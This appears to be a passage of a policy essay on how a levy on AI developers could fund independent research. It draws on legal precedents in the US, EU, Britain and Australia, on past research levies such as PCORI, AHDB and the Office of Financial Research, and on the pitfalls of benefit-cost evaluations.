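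One answer is to make the institute part of the government for this purpose without putting it under a minister. In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government under the First Amendment, although the law creating it said otherwise, because Congress had set it up to pursue public goals and the government permanently controlled most of the seats on its board. PCORI would probably meet the same test, since the Comptroller General appoints most of its board.

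An article by a university researcher is harder to describe as government speech, even if a levy paid for the study. A better model may be Board of Regents v. Southworth (2000), in which students objected to a compulsory fee that supported campus groups they disliked. The Court allowed the fee as long as the university distributed the money without favouring particular viewpoints. An institute that judges proposals on their scientific merit, regardless of whether they are likely to embarrass a developer, should be easier to defend.

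The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have ruled on a levy that funds research critical of its payers. Its decision in Janus v. AFSCME (2018), which ended compulsory union fees for government employees, suggests that it has become more sympathetic to people who object to compulsory payments of this kind. Congress could reduce the risk of losing a challenge by collecting the levy as a tax and barring the institute from advertising and campaigning. The institute should also avoid implying that developers endorse its reports. Many advertisements funded by the beef levy credited "America's Beef Producers", and the Court left open whether a producer could win by showing that the public attributed the message to him.

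### Setting the rate and spending the money

The Constitution lets the government spend public money only if Congress has appropriated it by law. Payday lenders argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) broke this rule because it didn't need a new appropriation each year. Its director could instead take what the bureau reasonably needed from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, up to a legal cap that started at about $600 million a year and rose with inflation.

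In CFPB v. CFSA (2024), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding, which does not depend on annual appropriations. It ruled that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which the government can spend it. A research levy can therefore pay for five-year grants without a vote every year, but the law must appropriate the proceeds to the research body as well as impose the charge, or the money would stay in the Treasury.

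The next year's case was about who sets the rate. Phone companies pay part of their revenue from interstate and international calls into a fund that subsidises phone and internet services, for example in rural areas and schools. Congress didn't specify a rate, so the FCC sets it each quarter using a private nonprofit's estimate of what the fund needs. The rate had passed 36% by 2025. A federal appeals court struck down the system because it combined wide discretion for the FCC with a role for the nonprofit. The court also considered the charge a tax, although the FCC called it a fee.

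The Supreme Court reversed this decision by six votes to three in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). Congress had told the FCC to raise enough to fund certain kinds of service, so the FCC could not collect much more or much less than those services cost. The nonprofit could make estimates because the FCC had the final say.

An AI institute could propose a budget, and a government agency could approve it and set the levy rate. A $100 million budget would require a rate of 0.05% if the levy covered $200 billion of developers' revenue. But the agency would need real power to reject the proposal, and it could use that power to pressure the institute. Romer's plan, under which firms would pay industry boards of their choice, would be harder to defend in court unless an official could overrule the boards.

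Congress can avoid most of this legal risk by writing the rate into the law and leaving officials only to do the arithmetic, as it did with the PCORI fee. If it prefers a flexible rate, it should set a maximum. The 2025 ruling doesn't require one, but three justices wanted tighter limits on the FCC, and a future Court might agree with them.

### Levies imposed by US states

A state can tax companies based elsewhere, but the tax must meet four conditions set out in Complete Auto Transit v. Brady (1977). The company must have a substantial connection with the state, and the state must tax only its fair share of the company's business. The tax also can't discriminate against interstate commerce and must be fairly related to what the state provides. Since South Dakota v. Wayfair (2018), an online seller can have a sufficient connection without an office or warehouse in the state.

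If New York charged our example developer 0.2% of its worldwide revenue of $50 billion, the developer would owe $100 million. If all fifty states did the same, it would owe $5 billion, a tenth of its revenue. Courts use this kind of calculation to test whether a state is taking more than its share. If $3 billion of the revenue came from customers in New York and the state applied the levy only to that revenue, the developer would owe New York $6 million. If every state did the same, they could collect no more than $100 million in total.

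States also have to be careful about who receives the money. Massachusetts once charged dealers for all the milk they sold in the state, including milk from other states, and gave the proceeds to Massachusetts dairy farmers. The Supreme Court struck this down in West Lynn Creamery v. Healy (1994), because local farmers got back more than the charge cost them while their competitors got nothing. A New York levy that gave research grants to New York AI companies might fail for the same reason. Grants to universities would be safer, especially if universities in other states could apply.

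State constitutions can add obstacles. In 1997 California's supreme court allowed the state to charge companies that had contributed to lead pollution and spend the money on children at risk of lead poisoning. It treated the charge as a regulatory fee, which needed only a simple majority in the legislature. Voters changed the rules in 2010, so most such charges now count as taxes and need a two-thirds majority. A Californian AI levy would probably need a two-thirds majority too.

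Congress can also override, or preempt, state laws. The Internet Tax Freedom Act already bans discriminatory state taxes on electronic commerce, and companies have used it to challenge Maryland's tax on digital advertising. A state that taxed online AI services but not similar services sold offline could expect the same challenge.

The draft Great American AI Act would go further by imposing a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that states could still apply general laws and regulate how companies offer and use AI products. In its assessment, the ban would most affect laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

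A research levy might survive a court challenge, depending on how the state wrote it. A charge on AI sales within the state looks like a tax on products already in use. A charge on the computing power used for training looks more like regulation of development. This is particularly true if a developer that doesn't pay has to stop training models, as under New York's oversight charge. A state could reduce the risk by putting the levy in its tax code and punishing late payment with interest and fines.

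The draft is unlikely to pass. In June, Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) called its odds daunting, partly because House Democratic leaders were preparing their own AI plans. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a much broader ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Even if the draft passed, it would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

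The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the federal government can sue. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) predicts that the government will argue that New York's act interferes with interstate commerce, conflicts with federal rules and violates the First Amendment by forcing companies to disclose their safety procedures.

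The last argument is about disclosure and needn't affect a levy. But if a state puts a levy and disclosure rules in the same act, it should specify that the levy remains in force if a court strikes down the disclosure rules. State laws normally stay enforceable until a court blocks them, so developers would have to keep paying until then.

### The European fee on large platforms

Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union already charges some technology companies for the cost of supervising them. The charge applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which have extra duties such as assessing the risks their services create. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises them and collects the charge.

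The Commission estimates its costs for the following year and divides them among the services in proportion to their average monthly users, with some adjustments. Suppose the costs are €60 million and the services have 1.2 billion users between them, counting a person once for each service. A service with 100 million users would owe about €5 million. But according to europe.pub, the fee can't exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit in the previous year, so a provider with a profit of €4 billion would pay no more than €2 million.

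A company that made a loss pays nothing. Meta and TikTok complained that this favoured unprofitable rivals with many users (Arbiterz, *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*). This would be a bigger problem for AI, because several frontier developers have made enormous losses. The Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If OpenAI makes a loss, it could owe nothing for the supervision of one of the world's most popular AI services.

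The fee pays for some technical studies, although it isn't a research levy. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) shows that the €42.6 million spent on supervision in 2025 included €3.5 million for nine contracts on subjects such as financial scams and how platforms recommend content. Another €1 million went to the EU's centre for studying algorithms.

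The Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million that year, but it hired staff later than planned. It will take the surplus of almost €15.7 million into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. This is fair to companies paying for supervision, but a research body needs to be able to keep unspent money. Otherwise a delay in one year's grants could reduce its income two years later.

Meta and TikTok sued over their 2023 fees. Companies had counted their users in different ways, and some wanted their figures kept confidential, so the Commission had made its own estimates using data from two analytics firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It explained the method in an annex to each company's bill.

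In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, accepted that the Commission could use the same method for every company. But it annulled TikTok's bill because the Commission should have adopted the method, an essential part of calculating the fee, in a delegated act. The Commission must consult national experts on this type of secondary legislation, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. Meta won its parallel case on the same day.

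The companies didn't get their money back immediately. The court had found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it worried that immediate refunds would leave the Commission unable to supervise anyone. It therefore kept the bills in effect until the Commission corrected the mistake, but for no more than 12 months after the judgment became final. The Commission appealed in November 2025, which delayed the start of those 12 months.

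By March 2026 there were 11 cases about the fee. Google, Amazon, the fashion retailer Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had also sued. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) reports that companies were challenging the use of a whole group's profits as well as the user figures. Every company the Commission charged in 2025 still paid on time, including those that had sued, for a total of €54.8 million.

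User counts have also been disputed outside the fee cases. Stripchat told the Commission that it had about 31 million monthly users, after excluding the 49% of visitors who viewed only one page. The Commission thought the original data already excluded most of these people and used a figure of about 62 million. In October 2026 the General Court sided with the Commission, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026). It found that the lack of an official counting method didn't by itself make the rules too uncertain. By November the Commission still hadn't adopted an official method for designating very large platforms.

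A levy on revenue would avoid arguments about visitors who leave after one page, but it would create arguments about what counts as AI revenue. The law should define AI revenue itself or state exactly what kind of regulation must define it. The Commission made the mistake of leaving its own definition to a note attached to the invoice.

The EU would also find a research levy harder to pass than a supervisory fee. Its treaties generally require all 27 governments to agree to tax measures. A charge that covers the cost of supervising the payers can avoid this requirement, but one that funds research for the general public might well count as a tax, which a single government could block.

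### Britain and Australia

British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, so a company that objects to a levy usually has to show that ministers went beyond the powers Parliament gave them. After the First World War, the government charged a dairy company twopence a gallon for permission to buy milk in certain areas. The courts ruled in Attorney-General v Wilts United Dairies that the charge was unlawful because Parliament hadn't clearly authorised it. The American rule in the cable television case is similar.

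The gambling levy is much harder to challenge in court, because the Gambling Act expressly gives ministers the power to impose it. The act also restricts how the money is spent, to purposes such as dealing with gambling addiction and other harm. Ministers couldn't use this power to charge AI developers, or spend gambling companies' money on AI research. They would need a new act, which should at least say who pays and what the money is for, and require Parliament to approve the rate.

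Under section 55 of Australia's constitution, a law that imposes a tax can deal only with imposing it, and anything else in the same law has no effect. The farm levy reforms that began in 2025 therefore needed separate acts for imposing the charges, collecting them and paying out the money.

Under Australia's constitution, an act that imposes a tax can't deal with anything else. Parliament broke this rule in 1989 with a charge on blank cassette tapes, meant to compensate musicians for home copying. Tape sellers would have paid a private body that represented copyright owners, and the government argued that the charge therefore wasn't a tax. In Australian Tape Manufacturers Association v Commonwealth (1993), the High Court ruled by four votes to three that it was a tax, and struck down the scheme because the same act also changed copyright law. An AI levy paid directly to an independent institute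 could fail in the same way, so Australia would need one act to impose the levy and another to create the institute.

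## Keeping a levy in force

A levy that survives every court challenge can still stop paying for research. It may expire before the legislature renews it, as the gas surcharge did, or the payers may vote to end it. Sometimes firms keep paying, but the government leaves the money unspent or spends it on something else. A government can also cut its own research spending and use the levy to replace it.

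### A deadline that Congress missed

The PCORI fee and its trust fund were due to end on 30 September 2019. Members of Congress had introduced several bills to renew the fund, mostly for 7 to 10 years, according to the Congressional Research Service, but none had passed by the deadline. Two short-term spending laws let PCORI keep using the fund until 20 December but didn't renew the fee, so an employer whose plan year ended on 31 October 2019 appeared to owe nothing.

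Burr & Forman's *PCORI Fee Resurrected* corrected a blog post from that summer in which the same lawyer had announced the end of the fee. On 20 December, President Trump signed a large spending act that extended the fund and the fee for ten years. The act also covered plan years that had ended since the deadline, so our employer had to pay after all.

PCORI apparently lost no fee revenue, because employers pay in July of the calendar year after their plan year ends. Some employers had presumably stopped counting the people on their plans. The IRS's *10-Year extension of Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund fee* let employers count by any reasonable method for plan years ending in the 12 months after the original deadline.

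The renewal also ended the transfers from Medicare, and Congress increased the Treasury's contribution to replace them, according to the Partnership to Improve Patient Care, a coalition that supported renewal.

Winston & Strawn's *PCORI Ten Year Extension Requires Filing This July 31st*, a law firm's notice to employers, called the extension of the fee unfortunate. The notice doesn't show that employers lobbied against the fee, and they may have cared more about other parts of the act. Businessolver's *PCORI Fee Gets 10 Year Extension* (2019) notes that the act also repealed three other taxes from the health reform law, including the "Cadillac tax" on expensive health plans. An employer that expected to pay the Cadillac tax had little reason to fight the whole act over a fee of a few dollars per person.

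The next deadline for extending the fee is 30 September 2029. I don't know of any bill to do so, and Congress may well wait until the last moment, as it did before. But PCORI has to plan now because its studies take five years on average. A typical study approved in December 2026 would finish more than two years after the fund closes, so PCORI must either set aside the money in advance or start fewer long studies.

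A legislature could reduce this problem by voting in year seven on whether to renew a ten-year levy. If it voted no, the research body would have three years to finish its studies.

### How British growers voted out their levies

British potato and horticulture businesses used to pay statutory levies to the Agriculture and Horticulture Development Board (AHDB), which funded research and crop protection. Three growers in Lincolnshire campaigned for a vote on the horticulture levy. The Press and Journal's *AHDB potato levy ballot opens for growers* reports that 176 potato businesses then requested a vote on the potato levy. Judging by the turnout, that was about 9% of those eligible, so they would probably have fallen just short of the threshold for a vote under the American soybean rule.

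In the potato ballot, levy payers had one vote each on whether the statutory levy should continue. AHDB also published the results weighted by how much each voter paid. The sources are AHDB's *Horticulture Ballot Outturn* and Farming News' *Levy fee payers vote against the AHDB potato levy*.

| Ballot in early 2021 | Turnout | Against the levy, one vote per payer | Against the levy, weighted by payment |
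|---|---|---|---|
| Horticulture | 69% | 61% | 43% |
| Potatoes | 64% | 66% | 63% |

Potato growers voted 64% against the levy, and potato buyers, who paid a separate levy, voted 82% against. That result was clear whether or not votes were weighted by the amount of levy paid. In horticulture, however, the average supporter paid about twice as much as the average opponent, so weighting the votes reversed the result. AHDB's chair called the result complex, and the campaigners accused him of trying to skew it. Both ways of counting are defensible, but a legislature needs to choose one before the vote.

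Horticulture also covers many crops. The farming minister told Parliament that growers of soft fruit, tree fruit and mushrooms had voted to keep a levy (Hansard, 2022). They lost it because the ballot counted all horticultural growers together, whereas separate ballots would have let them keep it.

The ballots weren't binding on ministers. AHDB kept collecting the levy for 2021/22 while the UK, Scottish and Welsh governments decided what to do, which angered some of the growers who had voted to end it, according to Farmers Weekly's *Potato growers vote overwhelmingly to scrap AHDB levy*. The government then held a consultation, and HortiBiz's *Defra urged to respect levy vote result* reports that campaigners feared it would overturn the vote. Ministers brought the repeal to Parliament in May 2022, more than a year after the ballots.

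AHDB was winding down its potato work soon after the vote. The minister acknowledged that some growers were worried about losing research, and kept both industries within AHDB's legal remit so that growers could still pay it voluntarily or buy its services. Voluntary payment brings back the free-rider problem. A mushroom grower who wants research on a disease now has to persuade other growers to share the cost.

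Discontent had been growing for some time. Ali Capper of the National Farmers' Union said in South West Farmer's *Growers react to AHDB horticulture ballot results* that many growers felt disappointed or disengaged with how AHDB spent their levy. A critic quoted in Agriland's *Growers welcome 'No' vote on AHDB potato levy* said the vote was growers' first chance to express their discontent. If these growers had chosen the levy rate every three years, as Australian wool growers do, AHDB might have been warned earlier and might have kept a smaller levy instead of losing it entirely.

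### Paying for a repository that never opened

The US Nuclear Waste Fund was meant mainly to pay for disposing of used nuclear fuel, although that work included decades of scientific study. A 1982 law charged utilities a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity, so a reactor that generated 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year owed $8 million. World Nuclear News' *Zero day for US nuclear waste fee* puts the industry's total fees at about $750 million a year. In return, the Department of Energy was supposed to start taking the fuel in 1998.

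In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the first site to consider for a repository. Kavulla (2015), testifying for state utility regulators, told Congress that the government had invested over $11 billion in the site by 2010, when the Obama administration called it unworkable and began to dismantle the programme. The utilities still had to pay the levy, although no repository had opened.

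Estimates of the unspent balance in 2013 and 2014 ranged from $24 billion (World Nuclear News, *Court orders halt to nuclear waste fees*) to $34 billion (the industry's figure, in Power Magazine). The fund was earning over $1 billion a year in interest, more than the utilities were paying in. But the department couldn't spend the balance without appropriations from Congress, so a dedicated fund didn't ensure that anyone built the repository.

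The utilities and state regulators sued. The law required the energy secretary to check whether the fee matched the cost of disposal, which the department couldn't do properly without a plan for the waste. In November 2013 a federal appeals court ordered the secretary to propose a fee of zero. According to Pillsbury, the law firm that represented the industry, the court called it "quite unfair" to charge utilities for a "hypothetical option".

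The secretary sent Congress the proposal in January 2014 while asking the court to reconsider. The court refused in March, and the fee fell to zero in May. Troutman Energy Report's *D.C. Circuit Denies En Banc Review of Nuclear Waste Fees Ruling* (2014) explains that the government could resume charging once it completed an adequate evaluation.

Reactors kept producing waste after the fee stopped. Earth Track's *Nuclear Waste Fund* criticises this outcome and suggests that holding new payments in escrow, out of the government's reach until it made progress, would have been reasonable. I agree for waste, since somebody will eventually have to pay for disposal. Escrow makes less sense for research, because a large unspent balance may mean the levy is too high.

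A research levy could instead adjust automatically. Suppose a research body spends $100 million a year and the law lets it keep up to $200 million in uncommitted funds. If it has $250 million, next year's levy falls from $100 million to $50 million. The research body can still spend $100 million, and the payers get a reduction without going to court.

### An office that its own department cut

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) studies threats to the American financial system, and large financial companies pay for it. Congress created it in 2010 because officials had lacked important data during the financial crisis. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* requires payment from bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets and certain other financial companies that the Federal Reserve supervises.

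The same law protects the money unusually well. The OFR can spend it without a yearly vote in Congress, and the White House budget office can't control when it is released, though it can for PCORI's money. The law also says the money isn't government money. Automatic budget cuts have still held back a little of it each year, including $5.4 million in fiscal 2025, though the withheld money became available again the next year.

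The OFR's main weakness is that it belongs to the Treasury Department. Its director sets the budget in consultation with the treasury secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025), and the secretary sets the schedule of charges. An administration that dislikes the research can therefore cut the research and the levy without asking Congress.

The first Trump administration cut the Office of Financial Research's staff. *U.S. Treasury’s Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (Kutler, 2026) reports that the workforce fell from 210 to 152 in fiscal 2018 and that the office cut another 40 positions soon afterwards. Staff numbers recovered to 205 under President Biden by January 2025.

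Opponents in Congress had less success. Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* recounts that the House passed a bill to abolish the office in 2017, and that Senator Ted Cruz introduced others in 2019, 2021 and 2023. None became law. In 2025 Republicans tried again through budget reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures with a simple majority.

The House version would have limited both the yearly charges and the fund's balance to about $16 million. The fund had $74 million uncommitted, so about $58 million collected for research would have gone into the government's general account. The Senate Banking Committee's *One Big Beautiful Bill* proposed closing the office and keeping only its data collection for an important interest-rate benchmark. According to The American Prospect, the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, ruled that this was a policy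 change rather than a budget measure, so it couldn't stay in the bill.

The administration made deep cuts anyway. Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026) reports that the OFR had 196 employees at the start of Trump's second term and about 100 by March 2026, after many accepted offers to resign. Treasury then announced layoffs that would leave about 70. The table uses figures from the Office of Financial Research's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*.

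| Fiscal year | Charged to companies | OFR spending | Full-time equivalent staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $94.2 million | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $68.6 million | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $52.0 million | $62.0 million | 72 |

In 2026 the OFR expected to spend $13.7 million on benefits for former employees, more than the $13.2 million budget of its research centre. The cuts mainly save money for the companies that pay the levy, whose yearly bill should fall by $42 million between 2025 and 2027.

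Critics say the Office of Financial Research (OFR) duplicates other regulators' work and that nobody properly oversees its fees. Some overlap is likely, because several agencies study financial risk. But the OFR has made over $5 trillion of short-term lending visible to regulators for the first time. More than 50 former officials and academics, including two former heads of the Federal Reserve, wrote to Congress in 2025 to defend it.

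Some of the office's staff think the administration would rather not hear about risks, and told Government Executive that it had limited what the office published. The New Republic's *Trump Is Silencing Government Warning Signals of an Economic Crash* blames the banks, noting that Cruz received nearly $2 million from the securities and investment industry. Those donations don't prove that banks asked for the cuts. If banks did ask, they probably cared more about the findings than the cost, since companies this large would hardly notice a share of $94 million.

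Congressman Bill Foster introduced a bill in January 2026 to protect the office. According to Quiver Quantitative, it would guarantee a budget of at least $124.6 million, adjusted for labour costs, and stop the treasury secretary from influencing it. That would make quiet cuts harder, but the president would still nominate the director, who could spend the full budget on harmless topics. Moving the research outside the government, as Congress did with PCORI, would protect it better.

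### When public money shrinks

A government can weaken a levy's effect without changing the levy. PCORI's trust fund, for example, didn't keep up with inflation even with the larger Treasury contributions. The Congressional Research Service estimated that the fund would distribute $703 million in fiscal 2019, and the forecast for 2023 was almost the same, although prices had risen by nearly a fifth.

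A fixed government contribution that rises with inflation is safer than a levy that falls whenever the government's contribution does. A legislature might link the two to deter ministers from making cuts. If the government withdrew $50 million, the levy would fall by the same amount, and the research body would lose $100 million. But the companies paying the levy would save $50 million, which would give them a good reason to lobby for the cut.

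### Matching the safeguard to the threat

Each way of protecting a levy creates another weakness:

| Design choice | What it helps prevent | What it invites | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset | Companies paying long after the programme has stopped being useful | Expiry because the legislature is busy or divided | Hold the renewal vote three years early |
| Ballot of payers | Years of discontent with no outlet | Abolition, even if the public benefits | Let payers vote on advice or services for themselves, but not on research for the public |
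| Trust fund | Officials quietly spending the money on something else | A large balance that payers resent and politicians want to take | Lower the levy automatically when the balance is too high |
| Yearly appropriation | Spending that the legislature can't control | Companies paying while the legislature withholds the money | Appropriate several years' money at once |
| Permanent appropriation | Interruptions caused by budget disputes | Complaints about weak oversight, and cuts by whoever controls the budget | Put the research body outside the department and publish its accounts |

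A trust fund and a permanent appropriation work well together, because the fund reserves the money and the appropriation lets researchers use it. The nuclear fund was a trust fund without a permanent appropriation. The OFR had both, but a department that wanted to shrink it still controlled its budget.

No law can stop a later legislature from repealing the levy, so the research body also needs supporters who would object. Patients have an obvious reason to support research into which treatments work. It is harder to organise support for research meant to prevent a financial crisis that may never happen, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR) had to rely mainly on experts and a few members of Congress.

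## Judging whether the research was worth the money

A levy can stay in force for decades without anyone finding out whether its research was worth the money. Farm and gas research bodies have tried to find out by calculating benefit-cost ratios, and most of their published ratios look excellent.

### How a benefit-cost ratio works

Suppose a levy pays $10 million today to breed a new wheat variety. Farmers start growing it in year six, and it saves them $10 million a year until a newer variety replaces it after year fifteen. The savings add up to $100 million, but money is worth less the longer people have to wait for it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 61 cents today, and the $100 million in savings is worth about $60.5 million.

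The breeders don't deserve all the credit for the savings. If farm advisers and seed companies did half the work of getting the variety into the fields, an evaluator might credit the breeding with half the savings, or $30.3 million. Dividing this by the $10 million cost gives a ratio of 3.0. At a discount rate of 10%, the ratio would be 1.9.

The evaluator also has to guess what would have happened without the levy, which economists call the counterfactual. Perhaps another breeder would have produced an equally good variety a few years later. The levy then gets credit only for the years in between:

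| Without the levy, an equally good variety would have arrived | Savings credited to the levy | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $30.3 million | 3.0 |
| Five years later | $17.0 million | 1.7 |
| Three years later | $10.7 million | 1.1 |
| One year later | $3.7 million | 0.4 |

The farmers' savings are the same in every row. Nobody can observe when the other breeder would have succeeded, so an evaluator who wants a flattering answer can assume a date that produces one.

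### Returns on Australian farm research

The Council of Rural Research and Development Corporations' *Measuring economic, environmental and social returns* (2008) was then the largest evaluation of Australian farm research. The corporations commissioned it themselves and hired seven consultancies to do the calculations. Several government bodies, including the Treasury and the Productivity Commission, reviewed its guidelines.

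The corporations first picked 36 projects that they already considered highly successful. They had spent $265 million on these, and the consultants attributed $5.9 billion of benefits to that spending, or about $22 per dollar. Those benefits exceeded the $4.5 billion that the corporations had spent on about 600 projects over ten years, so the whole programme would have returned about $1.30 per dollar even if every other project had been worthless. This comparison is reasonable because it doesn't assume that the 36 projects were typical.

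The consultants also assessed 32 projects chosen at random, which returned an average of $11 per dollar. The council admitted that this sample was too small to be statistically representative. If it had been representative, the $4.5 billion would have produced almost $50 billion of benefits, with only $5.9 billion coming from the 36 projects that the corporations had picked as successes. That would mean the corporations had overlooked a lot of good research when they made their list. It seems more likely that a few very profitable projects pulled up the random sample's average.

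The average return can be high even when most projects lose money. If ten projects cost $1 million each, nine return $500,000 each and the tenth returns $105.5 million, the average return is $11 per dollar, but the median is 50 cents. The real projects included some extreme cases, such as $2 million of meat safety research that the council credited with $503 million of benefits. Levy payers should therefore ask for the median and the average without the best project, as well as the overall average.

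Whether a result counts as a benefit can also depend on who is evaluating it. The council included $10 million that the government saved on help for fishing communities because proposed marine protected areas had been moved elsewhere. A conservationist might have counted the move as a harm.

Later studies have found lower returns. *Valuing the impacts of agricultural research and development investments* (Cu 2026) cites an average ratio of 4.4 over 30 years for research that the corporations funded between 2014 and 2019. Hort Innovation, the horticulture corporation, reports a ratio of 3.4 for a sample of 14 projects, also over 30 years. In its 2018–19 sample, Hort Innovation could value the benefits of only 14 of 15 projects but counted the costs of all 15, which makes the estimate more conservative.

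How a corporation chooses which projects to evaluate matters at least as much as the arithmetic. The cotton corporation, CRDC, once commissioned an evaluation of two projects that it already knew had made a big difference to the industry. Wine Australia's *Benefit cost analysis 2017-18* says its main purpose is to demonstrate benefits. By contrast, the fisheries corporation, FRDC, evaluates a random selection of projects every year because its funding agreement with the government requires it to. Any levy law could include the same rule, and it would be safer still if an outsider drew the sample.

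Cu, who works for ACIL Allen, a consultancy that does these assessments for several corporations, acknowledges their weaknesses. The evaluator has to reduce farmers' slow and uneven adoption of a new method to a single assumption, and rely on expert judgement to estimate how much of a better harvest came from one project. He also thinks the usual assessment method undervalues research that rules out a bad idea. If a study shows that an expensive pest treatment doesn't work, farmers save the money they would have spent on it, yet the project may look like a failure because it produced nothing to sell.

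People also change the meaning of figures when they repeat them. ABARES, the government's agricultural research bureau, has estimated that each dollar spent on agricultural research returns almost $8 to farmers over ten years. *R&D delivers eightfold return*, in the Yorke Peninsula Country Times, presented this as the return on each dollar invested by the 15 corporations, which pay for only part of the country's farm research.

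A legislature can't decide whether to raise the levy from the average return alone, even if the average is accurate. Suppose the best $10 million of projects returns $100 million and the next $10 million returns $5 million. The average ratio is 5.25, but the second $10 million lost half its value. A high return also doesn't settle who should pay. The Productivity Commission wanted to cut the subsidy partly because farm research had such high returns.

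The corporations seem to recognise that their methods need work. AgriFutures' *Return on investment methodology review and enhancing data sharing* describes a review that covers all 15 corporations and was due to finish in December 2026.

### Statistical studies of American checkoffs

Evaluators can also use econometric methods, which work from the results of a whole industry. *The Role of Impact Assessment in Evaluating Agricultural R&D* distinguishes these from calculations that combine trial data with estimates of how many farmers adopted a technique. An econometric study of a checkoff typically compares sales or prices in years when the board spent a lot with those in years when it spent less, after allowing for other influences such as people's incomes. The analyst then estimates what farmers would have earned if the board had spent nothing.

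Federal law requires most checkoff boards to commission an independent evaluation at least every five years. GAO's 2017 review of the evaluations of eight programmes found estimated returns of $2.14 to $17.40 per dollar, but noted weaknesses in some of the methods. The boards paid for these studies and would prefer to publish high figures because they need to keep farmers' support. Much of the money went on advertising, so the ratios are weak evidence of the returns on research.

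The levy can also distort the results. Soybean farmers pay 0.5% of the sale price, so when a drought elsewhere pushes up prices, farmers earn more and the board has more to spend. A careless analyst would credit the board's spending for the farmers' higher revenue. The effects of research are even harder to measure because they may appear ten years after the money is spent.

### The gas institute's claim of eight to one

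The Gas Research Institute (GRI) had an incentive to publish high benefit-to-cost ratios, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved its surcharge each year based on expected benefits to customers. *How the Gas Research Institute Helped Transform the US Natural Gas Industry* gives a ratio of at least seven to one and estimates GRI's total benefits at between $11 billion and $132 billion. The top of that range is twelve times the bottom, so the estimate isn't much help in setting a budget.

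A later estimate is easier to check. It comes from a 2004 report for GRI by Athanasios Bournakis of the University of Illinois at Chicago, which Edelstein attached to his testimony in Missouri. Bournakis valued 81 of the 133 research results that GRI had put into commercial use between 1999 and 2003, the ones with significant economic benefits that he could measure. He estimated how much each product would save its users compared with the alternative, and discounted the savings at 5% above inflation. The savings totaled $4.94 billion, 8.0 times GRI's costs of $619 million.

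Some of his choices were cautious. He counted everything GRI spent in those five years, including money for research that hadn't produced anything yet, and gave no value to the other 52 results. But his estimate of the benefits relied on the sellers' own forecasts of product sales up to 2008. High-performance infrared burners alone accounted for between $612 million and $918 million of the benefits, although the sellers expected to sell no more than 190 of them.

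The choice of years also made GRI look better. A product that went on sale in 1999 probably came from research done several years earlier, when GRI had more money, but Bournakis divided the benefits by the smaller budgets of 1999 to 2003. If the research behind the 81 products had cost $1 billion, the ratio of benefits to costs would have been about five.

Research may also be only one cause of an industry's gains. Edelstein described how production of coalbed methane, a gas trapped in coal seams, grew from under 50 billion cubic feet a year in the 1980s to over 1,600 billion by 2003. He acknowledged that a federal tax credit had helped, along with GRI's research. It would be hard to say how much companies would have produced with the tax credit alone.

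The most thorough outside review was Wald's 1991 court ruling. She noticed that GRI seemed to have counted savings for people who switched to gas because of the research, although only savings for existing customers were supposed to count. For one group of projects, GRI had claimed benefit-cost ratios of 2.6 to 11.1. Because more than half the savings went to existing customers, Wald halved the benefits as a rough correction. The ratios were still 1.3 to about 5.6, so she accepted most of the projects.

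But she didn't require FERC to allow for the chance that a project would fail. GRI claimed a success rate of 30%, apparently more than twice the average for American industry. If research is the only cost, a project with a 30% chance of returning $2.60 per dollar, and otherwise returning nothing, returns 78 cents per dollar on average.

Wald relied on GRI's own figures. FERC's staff hadn't independently evaluated GRI's new analysis, and FERC had refused to let industrial customers see the documents behind it. Outsiders have supported gas research in general. MIT's *The Future of Natural Gas*, for example, recommended considering reviving a public-private programme funded outside the federal budget. But such support doesn't confirm that GRI's research returned eight dollars for every dollar spent.

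### PCORI's aspirin trial

PCORI's $18.2 million trial of two aspirin doses, ADAPTABLE, shows how hard it is to value a medical study even when its answer is clear. Doctors had long given aspirin to people with heart disease, but *Redefining the Roles of Aspirin across the Spectrum of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* shows how uncertain the early evidence on dose was. In a 1994 analysis of many trials, doses of 160 to 325 milligrams cut the odds of a heart attack, stroke or similar event by 28%, give or take 3 points, while lower doses cut them by 16%, give or take 11 points. In 2009, *Aspirin Resistance* cited a larger analysis that favoured 75 to 150 milligrams a day.

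ADAPTABLE compared the doses directly. *Effectiveness and Safety of Enteric-Coated vs Uncoated Aspirin* describes how researchers searched electronic health records at 40 centres and one insurer for suitable patients, and enrolled them between April 2016 and June 2020. A computer randomly assigned about 15,000 people to take either 81 or 325 milligrams of aspirin a day. The patients and their doctors knew the assigned dose.

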